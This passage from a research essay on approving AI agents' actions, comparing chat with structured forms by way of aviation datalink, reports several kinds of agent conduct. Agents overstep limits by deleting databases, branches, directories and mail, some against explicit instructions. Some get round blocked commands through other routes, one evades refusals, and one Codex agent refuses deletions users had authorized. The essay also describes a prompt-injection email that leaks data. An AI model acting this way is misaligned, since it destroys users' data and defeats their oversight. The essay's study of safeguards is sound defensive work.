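Compaction can also remove the instruction from the classifier's input. Claude Code does not store limits from the chat as rules, so the classifier has to find them in the conversation each time it checks an action. If the message is gone, neither the agent nor the classifier has the limit. The second check then doesn't help prevent the agent from breaking it, much as a second pilot doesn't help if both pilots overlook the same line.

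Users can instead put lasting instructions in a project file called CLAUDE.md, which the software rereads after compaction. This keeps the instructions from being lost, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. Wang and colleagues consider such a written policy "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". In one of Zhong's reports, an agent that had broken a rule wrote that it would get focused on the problem and "skip the step of checking the rules". That explanation is weak evidence, because a model's account of its own behavior may not match what caused it.

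Agents can also act on permission that the user's words did not give. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% through, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without mentioning a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session.

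In Anthropic's internal incidents, agents acted on everyday requests that were ambiguous. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it deleted branches from the shared copy of the project, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A form that required the user, not the agent, to specify the exact branch or job would have exposed the ambiguity.

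A refusal can be as ambiguous as a permission, because refusing one command doesn't show whether the user objects to the command itself or to its purpose. One of Salerno's interviewees was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask first, and refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer concluded that it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that it may have found a legitimate alternative, and an interview can't establish which it was without a log of the commands. Designers often intend agents to continue after a refusal, as in the four cases where OpenAI's agents took a safer route.

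For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a standing rule that blocks the action. The rule still applies after compaction, but it matches the command as written, and an agent can often get the same result with a different command. For example, blocking the usual delete command does not stop a Python script from deleting the same file. In 77 of Zhong's reports, restrictions on the agent's built-in file tools did not apply to commands it ran in the shell.

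Limiting what the agent can access avoids the problem of wording. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, meaning one used by a live service. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to settings that let the agent write to production systems during a development task. If that is right, cutting off the agent's access to the database would have prevented the deletion, whatever the user typed and however the agent wrote the command.

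## Experiments on approval prompts for AI agents

Usage figures can show that people approve dangerous actions, but not whether a better prompt would have stopped them. Researchers can test this by giving people the same requests with different prompts and counting the mistakes. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026, mostly with small groups and short sessions.

### Adding facts to the prompt

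Some actions look harmless until the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier. Suppose a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then requests approval to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

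*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval prompts on scenarios like this one. The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities. Twenty people used each prompt, and each person decided on six harmless requests and six unsafe ones, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
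|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments, such as the file and recipient | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 seconds |

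The last prompt quoted the user's restriction at the top. Just above the buttons, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the restriction. Reviewers could check the statement by opening the log entries it was based on.

The fuller prompts seem to have helped reviewers tell safe requests from unsafe ones, rather than only making them more suspicious. Under a standard signal detection model, greater suspicion alone would have led reviewers to refuse about 29% of harmless requests by the time their unsafe approvals fell to 24%, but they refused 14%.

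Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from adding facts, and the benefit of rearranging them is much less certain. The two groups shown the same facts differed by only ten unsafe approvals. After adjusting for differences between tasks, participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a change of -7.9 percentage points (95% interval -19.7 to 3.8). The new arrangement could therefore have cut unsafe approvals by more than half or slightly increased them. Each participant decided on six unsafe requests, so two unusually trusting people in one group could account for most of the gap. A new study would need at least 75 people per prompt, instead of 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this size.

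The new arrangement also made no difference in the hardest cases. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The best prompt took about twice as long to answer as the conventional one, and participants rated it as considerably more work. But it was about five seconds faster to answer than the full log.

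This experiment is better evidence about what to show people than about whether structured prompts work better than chat, because an agent's software could put all of these facts in a chat message. The user's restriction was itself an ordinary sentence. But the facts have to come from a reliable source. Hossain and colleagues designed the prompt to use a record of what the agent did, never the agent's own account. A chat in which the agent describes its own request would lack that protection.

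### When unsafe requests are rare

Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than most users would see. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and only 10 are unsafe. If people made errors at the same rates as in the experiment, they would approve about 5.5 unsafe actions and refuse about 82 harmless ones with the conventional prompt. With the best prompt, they would approve about 2.4 unsafe actions and refuse about 140 harmless ones.

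With the better prompt, people would therefore stop about three more unsafe actions, but they would also refuse 58 more harmless ones, or about 19 for each additional unsafe action stopped. Answering all the requests would also take nearly five hours longer, if we treat the median times as averages. That is a good trade if the unsafe action would send customer records to a stranger, but probably not if it would put a file in the wrong folder. With either prompt, only about one refusal in 20 would stop something unsafe.

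The error rates would probably change, because people look less carefully for things they seldom see. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among ordinary ones and approved it 86% of the time, compared with 55% for the conventional prompt here. The tasks and participants were different, but if the 86% applied, people would approve about 8.6 of the 10 unsafe actions. People who expect harmless requests would probably also refuse fewer of them, so the figures of 82 and 140 may be too high. The simulator studies of datalink had the same problem with planted errors.

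A more realistic test, with only 1 unsafe request in 100, is possible. To collect 120 decisions on unsafe requests, 20 people would each have to answer 600 requests. At 33 seconds per request, that would take each person five and a half hours. The work would be tedious, but we also need to know how tedium affects people's decisions.

Software could also reduce the number of requests that people have to read. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent made from which data. In a separate test without participants, it flagged 113 of 120 violations and 7 of 120 harmless actions, counting cases with too little evidence to decide as flagged. At those rates, it would flag about 9 of the 10 unsafe requests in the example and 58 of the 990 harmless ones. A person could then review those 67 requests more carefully than they could review all 1,000.

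When the monitor blocked everything it flagged, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. None of the prompts reduced unsafe actions by as much, though the monitor was tested with small models and scripted attacks. The monitor needs a complete record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing, it caught 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%.

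### Summaries and false confidence

A statement of consequences is a kind of summary, and summaries can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

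In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, a long log of steps with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary on finished tasks. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, an impression that a flowchart would encourage.

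The final study compared an improved checklist, linked to the log, with the log alone. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Result | Log alone | Log with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

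Two more correct judgments out of 48 could easily be due to chance. The increase in misplaced confidence was large but also uncertain with so few people, and its 95% interval only just excludes zero. One possible cause is that the checklist put a green check mark next to any requirement marked as met in the agent's log, even when the log was wrong.

Hossain and colleagues found the opposite, with participants' confidence matching their accuracy somewhat better when they saw the consequence statement than when they saw the plain log. The consequence statement left the verdict to the reviewer and was always correct, while the checklist gave verdicts that were sometimes wrong. These differences might explain the conflicting results, but nobody has tested this. Hossain and colleagues want a follow-up in which some summaries are deliberately wrong, to see whether reviewers notice.

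A passing software test can have the same effect as a green check mark. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

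Participants who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with visibly failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so a larger study needs to confirm the drop. If it holds up, a warning about agents' mistakes would have to come just before the risky request to do much good.

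### Choosing when to ask

Checking an agent's work partway through can save time if early mistakes spoil everything that follows. In such a task, an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes all *n* steps correctly with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 93% of its steps right will complete a 16-step task only 31% of the time.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) used this reasoning to decide when an agent should stop for confirmation. Their method weighs the time a check takes against the expected time to find the first mistake and redo the steps after it. They tested it with 48 people who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task under two conditions, one with checks along the way and the other with a single check at the end.

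Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

Six of every seven trials contained an error, so these savings would shrink with a more reliable agent. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a 16-step task would succeed 98% of the time and most checks would find no error. The method also accounts only for time, so it could let an agent delete files without asking if a check there would not save time on average. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions.

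If approval fatigue were the main problem, asking people for approval less often should make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was traveling.

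One group of participants decided on all 18 actions. For another group, a model automatically approved eight necessary actions and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. The first group blocked 60% of the excessive actions, and the second blocked 54%. Cutting the prompts nearly in half therefore did not make people more careful, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Participants spent only about eight seconds on each prompt.

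A third group set standing rules before the day began. They chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask, or could never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. This group blocked only 40% of the excessive actions. After adjustment, that was 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve each action individually (95% interval: 8 to 32 points).

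The rules did little because people chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that came up, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, a person approved 133 at the time. Some participants approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

Yan's experiment can't show why people who set rules approved more. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected, so they read the prompts less carefully. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among only the participants who were randomly assigned. All three groups felt about equally in control.

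More specific rules might work better, because a broad "never" can block useful actions and a broad "always" can permit harmful ones. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people used a prompt that let them limit "Always Allow" to, for example, one folder. They chose a lasting permission in 46% of decisions, compared with 13% when the permission covered everything a tool could do. The software asked again if the agent went outside the limit, which makes lasting permission safer only if people read the second prompt.

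The same participants also typed prohibitions in their own words, and the software translated these into fixed rules. It enforced 45 of the 48 correctly. The three failures involved vague wording such as "don't touch my photos". At least in simple cases, people can apparently state a limit in ordinary language and have software enforce it as a rule, if the software can flag wording it cannot interpret.

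Yan's results still give a reason for caution. Even for private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked every excessive action and no necessary ones. They could not have known this in advance, and neither would real users.

### Approving plans in chat or in a structured format

Approving a plan instead of each action means fewer decisions, but each decision covers more. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) compared two ways of reviewing plans from coding agents. The 16 participants, mostly developers and students, each planned one new feature in the normal plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and another with a system called Waypoint.

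In normal plan mode, participants read the plan as text and mainly typed their objections in chat. Waypoint divided the plan into assumptions, decisions and conditions that the finished work had to meet. Participants could comment on any part, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a condition. Comments were free text, so the plan was a structured document with conversation attached rather than a form with fixed replies.

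| Measure | Normal plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Separate requests, questions and comments | 54 | 83 |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software must do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests to change the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |

Waypoint seems to have shifted participants' attention from how the plan looked to what it would do. It also more than doubled the review time, which includes the time the agent took to revise the plan. Participants made fewer comments per minute with Waypoint, so part of the increase in comments may come from spending longer on the plan.

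Fifteen of the 16 participants said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but once again a test did not confirm this. Their quiz scores did not differ significantly, although the quiz had only three questions and could have missed a modest improvement. On average, participants were also more willing to let the agent go ahead, which is a benefit only if its plan should be approved.

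Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 plans. The agents followed 31 of the 33 requests that participants had added through Waypoint, compared with 11 of 18 from normal plan mode. We can't attribute the difference to the plan's layout, because Waypoint also instructed the agents to check each condition and save the evidence. All 32 results passed the researchers' tests of the required features, as did 16 results produced without a plan. The researchers did not plant dangerous steps in the plans, so the experiment doesn't show which format would help people catch one.

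### The missing test of chat against fixed replies

No published experiment seems to directly compare approving an agent's actions in chat with doing so through a structured form. Waypoint comes closest, but it concerns whole plans, changes several things at once and lets people write freely in both conditions. Hossain and colleagues compared structured prompts with each other, as did *Options, Not Clicks*.

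Researchers have compared chat with forms and other graphical interfaces for different tasks, and neither is consistently better. In *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting* (2026), people who reported a cybercrime rated a chatbot 6.5 out of 7 for ease of use and a form 5.9, but the difference was not significant. Some liked the chatbot's step-by-step guidance, while others found the form more direct. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) also found that neither a chatbot nor a dashboard was better overall.

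The balance between chat and graphical interfaces may change with practice. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) cites earlier work in which chat was easier to learn but lost some of its appeal as people became skilled with a graphical interface. People who approve agents' actions all day would soon become skilled, but they would also be the most likely to click without reading. None of these comparisons measured whether people gave permission they did not intend.

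A direct test would show everyone the same proposed actions and facts. Some participants would read them in a conversational message and others in fixed fields. Within each group, half would reply in their own words and half with buttons, because the format of the request and the format of the reply may have different effects. The researchers would count approvals of unsafe actions and refusals of harmless ones. They would also need to compare what the agent did with what each person meant to allow, because the agent may misunderstand a typed partial approval, and a person with only two buttons may approve more than they meant to.

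## What the datalink evidence suggests for approving agent actions

Nobody seems to have directly compared chat to fixed replies for approving agent actions, so the move from voice to datalink is useful as indirect evidence. How much we can learn from it depends on how closely the work of pilots and controllers resembles that of agents and the people who supervise them.

### How the roles match

An AI agent, like a pilot who wants to climb, proposes an action, waits for permission and then acts. The person who approves the action has the authority to refuse, as a controller does. But the two exchanges differ in who writes the text that authorizes the action and who has to read it.

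| Task | Datalink | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action | Pilot | Agent |
| Write the text that authorizes it | Controller | Usually the agent, in the approval prompt |
| Read that text correctly | Pilot | Person |
| Carry out the action | Pilot | Agent |
| Notice a mistake afterward | Mainly the controller | Person |

The person approving an agent's action therefore has the controller's authority but the pilot's reading task. A crew that sees the altitude it hoped for instead of the one assigned is most like a user who sees the command they expected instead of the one shown. The agent or its software is the closest parallel to a crew that agrees to a clearance but forgets to carry it out correctly.

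Pilots, who carry out the clearances, make most of the documented datalink errors. With agents, the best-measured failures are by the people approving actions. Fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a planted dangerous command. This contrast comes partly from how researchers collect the data, because an experiment on approval prompts can only record mistakes by the person answering them.

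In reports of real damage, however, Zhong and colleagues found poor user review in 105 of 290 cases, fewer than had mistakes by the model or weaknesses in the software. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes in which a coding agent did something its user thought was ruled out, or a control did not work as the user expected. In 17, the control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered. In five, the user relied on a written instruction that no software enforced, and in another five the user didn't know the agent or tool could do what it did. Only three involved a control that failed even though the user had understood it correctly. In one of those, Gemini CLI listed 14 rules against dangerous commands as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice.

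Yan's sample has the opposite bias. It includes only cases where the user had a clear expectation of control, and people who click through prompts without reading them may not have one. Users also write the reports and may describe the agent's mistakes more readily than their own. Still, enough agent failures happen on the executing side for the datalink record to be relevant to both parties.

### Where the comparison is weak

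People who supervise agents can face far more requests than a flight crew. Wang and colleagues say that asking Claude Code to reorganize a program's login code could trigger dozens of approval prompts, whereas the crews in Mueller and Lozito's simulator got 10 to 14 messages in 40 minutes. Pilots have time for a careful reading procedure that takes half a minute, but when supervising an agent, such a procedure makes sense only for the few actions that could do serious harm.

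People who approve agent actions also have much less training than controllers and flight crews. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic course for trainee controllers at NATS, a British air traffic control company, which lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises. Someone who installs an agent can start approving its actions the same day. If trained crews misread clearances, untrained users will probably do no better, so lessons that software can enforce should carry over better than lessons that depend on careful reading.

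Datalink messages come mostly from a fixed list, while an agent can write any command. Designers can build a form with set fields for deleting records or sending a payment, but not for an arbitrary script. However, an agent's mistakes can be easier to undo, because software can often keep a copy of what the agent deletes, whereas a controller can't take back a climb that has already put two aircraft too close together.

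The largest difference may be hostile text. Attackers can hide instructions in the documents, web pages and emails that an agent reads (prompt injection). *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 agent events, includes a demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. An attacker could also write text that looks like the user's approval. Datalink offers little guidance here because its messages generally aren't authenticated either. An agent's software should accept approval only through a channel that the agent can't write to and that the text it reads can't reach.

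Most of the recent growth in recorded agent incidents came from incidents without an attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalog of 199 incidents, lists 77 of these for January to October 2026, up from 13 for all of 2025, while the number with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Prompt injection on coding agents is still the largest class, with 27 incidents. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, 32 involved data loss. The catalog depends on what people choose to publish, but these figures suggest that ordinary mistakes are a large part of the problem, and aviation has more to offer on mistakes than on attacks.

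### Attention and authority

Other writers on AI oversight have also drawn on aviation and automation research, but mostly on findings about attention and authority, not the wording of messages. Mitchell and colleagues start from a paradox that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, shifts and planted errors to check whether overseers are still paying attention. They also suggest that people record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, which serves the same purpose as the silent read in the cockpit.

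These proposals seem sensible, but there is little evidence on how well they work with agents over time. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that run computer networks, found no study mainly about how people cope with a working language-model agent over a long period.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the idea of an "authority gradient", in which a large gap in rank or experience stops the junior person from speaking up. It suggests an agent may be reluctant to challenge a request from a user or another agent. The crews who never refused a descent rate were similarly deferential, because they supposed the controller had an excellent reason. An agent should therefore have an equivalent of UNABLE, with a place to give the reason.

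Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. An approval prompt that hides the effect of a command leaves its user in this position.

### Keeping questions separate from permission

Several crews climbed after a controller had only asked when they could accept a higher level. Users of coding agents report the same kind of mistake, and Yan found in their reports an expectation that "a question is not an instruction to act". According to Cardosi and Lennertz, ICAO tells crews in its revised guidance that a negotiation is not a clearance, even when they could accept the proposed level immediately.

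In an aircraft this can only be advice, because nothing stops a pilot from climbing. An agent's software can enforce it by running an action only after a reply that counts as approval, regardless of what anyone has written in the chat. This lesson therefore transfers more strongly than any other. But the check covers only actions that need approval, so an agent with permission to edit files can still respond to a question about a file by changing it.

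### Holding an action until its condition is met

In New York's oceanic airspace, crews climbed early after about 1 in 520 of the messages that gave a start time and then a familiar instruction, even though nearly all of those messages began by telling them to stay at their current level. Careful wording did not eliminate the error, so when approval of an agent's action depends on a condition, it is safer for software to hold the action until the condition is true.

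The remedy applies well to agents, but the explanation for the error applies only partly. Pilots overlooked the start time largely because they were used to acting on the words that followed it. An agent can instead lose a condition because its software has removed the text. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called OpenClaw that purged the emails of a safety director at Meta's superintelligence lab. She thought the agent had summarized its conversation history and lost her instruction to wait for approval. If the software had stored that condition separately and blocked deletions until she approved, losing the instruction would not have mattered.

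Repeating an instruction does not ensure that an agent will follow it. *The Agent Incident Registry* reports that Replit's agent deleted a user's database after the user had repeatedly told it not to make changes.

A person reading a condition written by the agent may still miss it out of habit. ICAO's revised guidance advises controllers to use conditional clearances only when the efficiency gain outweighs the risk of a missed condition. The same test would often favor asking the user after the backup has finished, when there is no condition to overlook. If the user will be asleep by then, it is better to get approval earlier and hold the action until the backup finishes.

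### Approving what will actually run

Some crews accepted a new route without loading it, and some flight computers loaded the wrong point when several had the same name. In both cases, the aircraft was set to fly a different route from the one the pilot had accepted. Hossain and colleagues cite research on "approval laundering" in coding agents, where the action a user approves differs from the one that runs. They propose tying the approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and checking again if any of these change.

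This lesson also transfers strongly, but matching the text of a command is not enough. *Holding Agents Accountable* gives the example of an agent that got a folder's location wrong and deleted a user's home directory. If the user had been required to approve the exact command, they would have seen the command but not which files it would delete. For a deletion, the user needs to approve a list of files or records, and the software needs to delete only those.

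The approval also has to cover what happens if the action fails. Yan describes a report in which a Claude Code agent tried to move some folders, got an error because the destination was not empty, and then deleted the originals, losing five project directories. The account comes only from the user, but even if some details are wrong, permission to move a folder should not include permission to delete it.

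### Marked changes and approvals that expire

Software can easily highlight what has changed in a command, which might prevent mistakes like those crews made with revised routes. But the aviation evidence shows only that unmarked changes are a problem. Nobody has measured how much marking them helps, and the phrase LOAD NEW ROUTE, which designers added to mark such changes, confused some pilots. Highlighting also helps only if the person understood the earlier version. Someone who approved the first command without reading it would see one changed word in a command they had never checked. The evidence for applying this lesson to agents is therefore weak, though highlighting changes takes little effort.

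The case for a time limit is stronger for a single approval than for a standing one. A deletion approved yesterday may no longer be safe, like a clearance that arrives a day late. A time limit is a useful backup to rechecking the data, because software can't detect every relevant change.

Standing permissions are a different problem, because a pilot uses a clearance to climb only once. The argument for making these permissions expire comes from research on agents. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that no product they surveyed has a principled way to narrow it again.

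An approval should also expire when a newer one replaces it. One pilot in Cardosi and Lennertz's review did not understand that an amended clearance had canceled two earlier ones. If a user approves a revised deletion, the software should cancel the old approval and tell the user it has done so.

### A way to stop the agent

Controllers keep voice for urgent instructions, and people who supervise agents need a fast channel even more, since an agent can do damage in seconds. No user in Yan's 30 episodes reported noticing the problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes the user noticed only after damage had occurred. Users tried to intervene in at least 22 episodes, and they contained the problem fully in six, partly in eight and not at all in eight.

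The need for a way to interrupt applies strongly to agents, but the design should be different. A typed message works only if the agent obeys it, just as a radio call depends on the pilot. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to undo its changes without checking for unsaved work. A stop button should act on the software that runs the commands, so that the agent can't start anything else, including a cleanup.

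Stopping can also leave a task half done. In another of Yan's cases, one component reported an error although another had already completed the change, and retrying created duplicate work. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agents have to allow for slow replies and actions already under way. After a stop, the user needs to know what finished, what did not, and whether it is safe to continue.

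Datalink is weaker evidence for a separate negotiation channel. Crews call the controller after an UNABLE mainly because speech is quicker, and chat is not obviously quicker than a form. But people do need somewhere to negotiate. Codex Desktop rejected deletions that some users had authorized, showing only the words "blocked by policy". The users could not see which rule was responsible or approve an exception. When software blocks an action, it should show the reason and provide a way to approve that one action.

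Some of datalink's advantages come from moving messages off a shared radio frequency, and these do not apply to approving agent actions because a chat with an agent is already private.

### AI controllers with fixed commands

In tests of AI as an air traffic controller, a fixed set of commands was enough to prevent badly phrased instructions. Carvell and colleagues tested two programs, Hawk and Falcon, on simulated traffic using exercises from the NATS basic course. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths. Neither is a language model. Both could act only through a fixed software interface, and the researchers left radio phraseology out of the test.

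Instructors watched each program control three half-hour exercises. In January 2025, a certified assessor judged Hawk unsatisfactory in all four areas tested and Falcon satisfactory only at handing aircraft to neighboring controllers as agreed. In August, after changes, Hawk was satisfactory in three areas but not in safety. In comments on Hawk, the assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure that aircraft would stay apart, but no loss of separation.

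The fixed interface made every instruction valid, but the decisions could still be unsafe. An agent can likewise fill in an approval form correctly and still request a bad action. The people in these tests graded the programs rather than approving each instruction, so the results don't show how well people supervise through such an interface.

Fixed commands worked well for acting, but the instructors whose feedback improved Hawk explained its faults effectively in ordinary prose. They wrote, for example, that the program knew about conflicting traffic but seemed to miss the bigger picture. The developers then changed Hawk to identify conflicts earlier.

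NATS also teaches trainees to give clearances that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. The same standard would suit approvals for agents, so that an agent does no harm if the user then goes to lunch, loses their connection or forgets about the task.

Telling a language model to use fixed wording is a much weaker safeguard than limiting its commands. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller for a recorded flight around San Francisco Bay. They wrote five sets of instructions, from a brief description of the role to a long list of rules and examples. The models sounded like controllers but were often wrong about what to do. In one exchange, a model answered "Roger" when it should have handed the flight to another control tower. The most detailed instructions gave the worst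 results, because the models' errors built up over the conversation.

Six of the nine models were fairly small, and newer ones would probably do better. Performance recovered when the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with what the real controller had said, and this result may be more lasting. An agent might likewise work better from an accurate record of what its user has approved than from its own account of the conversation.

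### The case for conversation

Fixed replies work only when the designer has foreseen what the user will want to say. Most of the pilots in the South Pacific survey had switched to voice at some point to resolve a question about a clearance. Agents do a much wider range of work than airliners, so their users will more often need to say something the fixed replies don't cover.

Conversation can also prevent a bad request from reaching the approval stage. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which letting agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74%. That figure doesn't measure whether agents stayed within their permission, but an agent that has found out which files the user means is less likely to request the wrong deletion.

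Users' own words can also improve automatic checks. When the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built compared each action with the limits the user had set, it caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without that comparison, it caught 30 and raised more false alarms. A general warning about sensitive actions was not an adequate substitute for the user's stated limits.

Conversation is unreliable because people leave things out. One user told an agent, in effect, to leave recent notes alone and show the old ones before deleting them. The agent deleted thousands of current notes that had no backup. Yan notes that the message had no punctuation and could have been misread, so a more obedient agent might not have prevented the loss.

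Chat makes sense for working out what the user wants, and a form for authorizing it. Johnson and colleagues suggested a similar division for pilots, who would make a request by voice and then receive the clearance by datalink. In the simulator studies, crews had trouble when separate instructions arrived by voice and text at nearly the same time, which suggests that users should be able to give permission only through the form. They should still be able to stop the agent or add a limit through either channel, because the agent can usually ask again after an unnecessary stop, while an unintended permission may cause permanent damage.

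### Deleting old records after a backup

Suppose a company wants an agent to delete old customer records once tonight's backup finishes. In chat, an employee might type, "Can you clear out the old customer records after the backup?" With a form, the agent would propose the deletion and show the employee the database, the cutoff date, the number of records and the condition that the backup must finish first, with buttons to approve or refuse.

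| Step | How chat can fail | How the form can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the records | "Old" could refer to when the company created a record or last used it | The agent enters the wrong date, and the employee accepts it |
| Choose the database | The agent assumes the employee means the live one | The employee doesn't recognize the name |
| Set the condition | The agent loses the words "after the backup" | The backup finishes but has skipped these records |
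| Give permission | The agent treats a question as approval | The employee approves out of habit |
| Make an exception | The agent misunderstands which customers to keep | No button allows an exception |
| Stop | The agent reads the message too late | The button leaves the deletion half done |

The form shows the employee more of the assumptions, but not whether they are right. It also needs to show how important the data is. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose agents ran without approvals and deleted two tables from live database systems. Nothing was lost, because both were temporary tables that the developers had meant to rebuild. But none of the team's controls would have distinguished a temporary table from a critical one.

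A combined design would start with the chat, where the agent would ask what "old" means and whether to keep any customers. The software would then search the database itself and fill in the form. The form might show 48,200 records in the live customer database with no activity since December 2024, excluding two named accounts. The employee could approve, refuse, or go back to the chat to change something. Going back would cancel the form and produce a new one.

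After approval, the software would wait until the backup had finished and test it by restoring some of these records. It would then search again. If a customer had placed an order in the meantime, the software would leave that customer's record alone. If it found records that were not on the approved list, it would ask about them separately. If the backup had not finished by morning, the approval would expire.

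The software should also keep the deleted records recoverable for a while, unless privacy law or the customers themselves require immediate deletion. Where Zhong and colleagues' reports showed when users noticed the harm, most noticed immediately, but 10% noticed only later and 8% were still unaware of it. A month would give the company time to discover a mistake.

Under this design, the agent could still delete records that the company needs for a lawsuit, because the lawsuit might not be noted in the database and the employee might not know about it. If the agent asked whether there was any reason to keep the records, the employee might think to check with the legal department. A form could ask the same question only if someone had thought to include a field for it.
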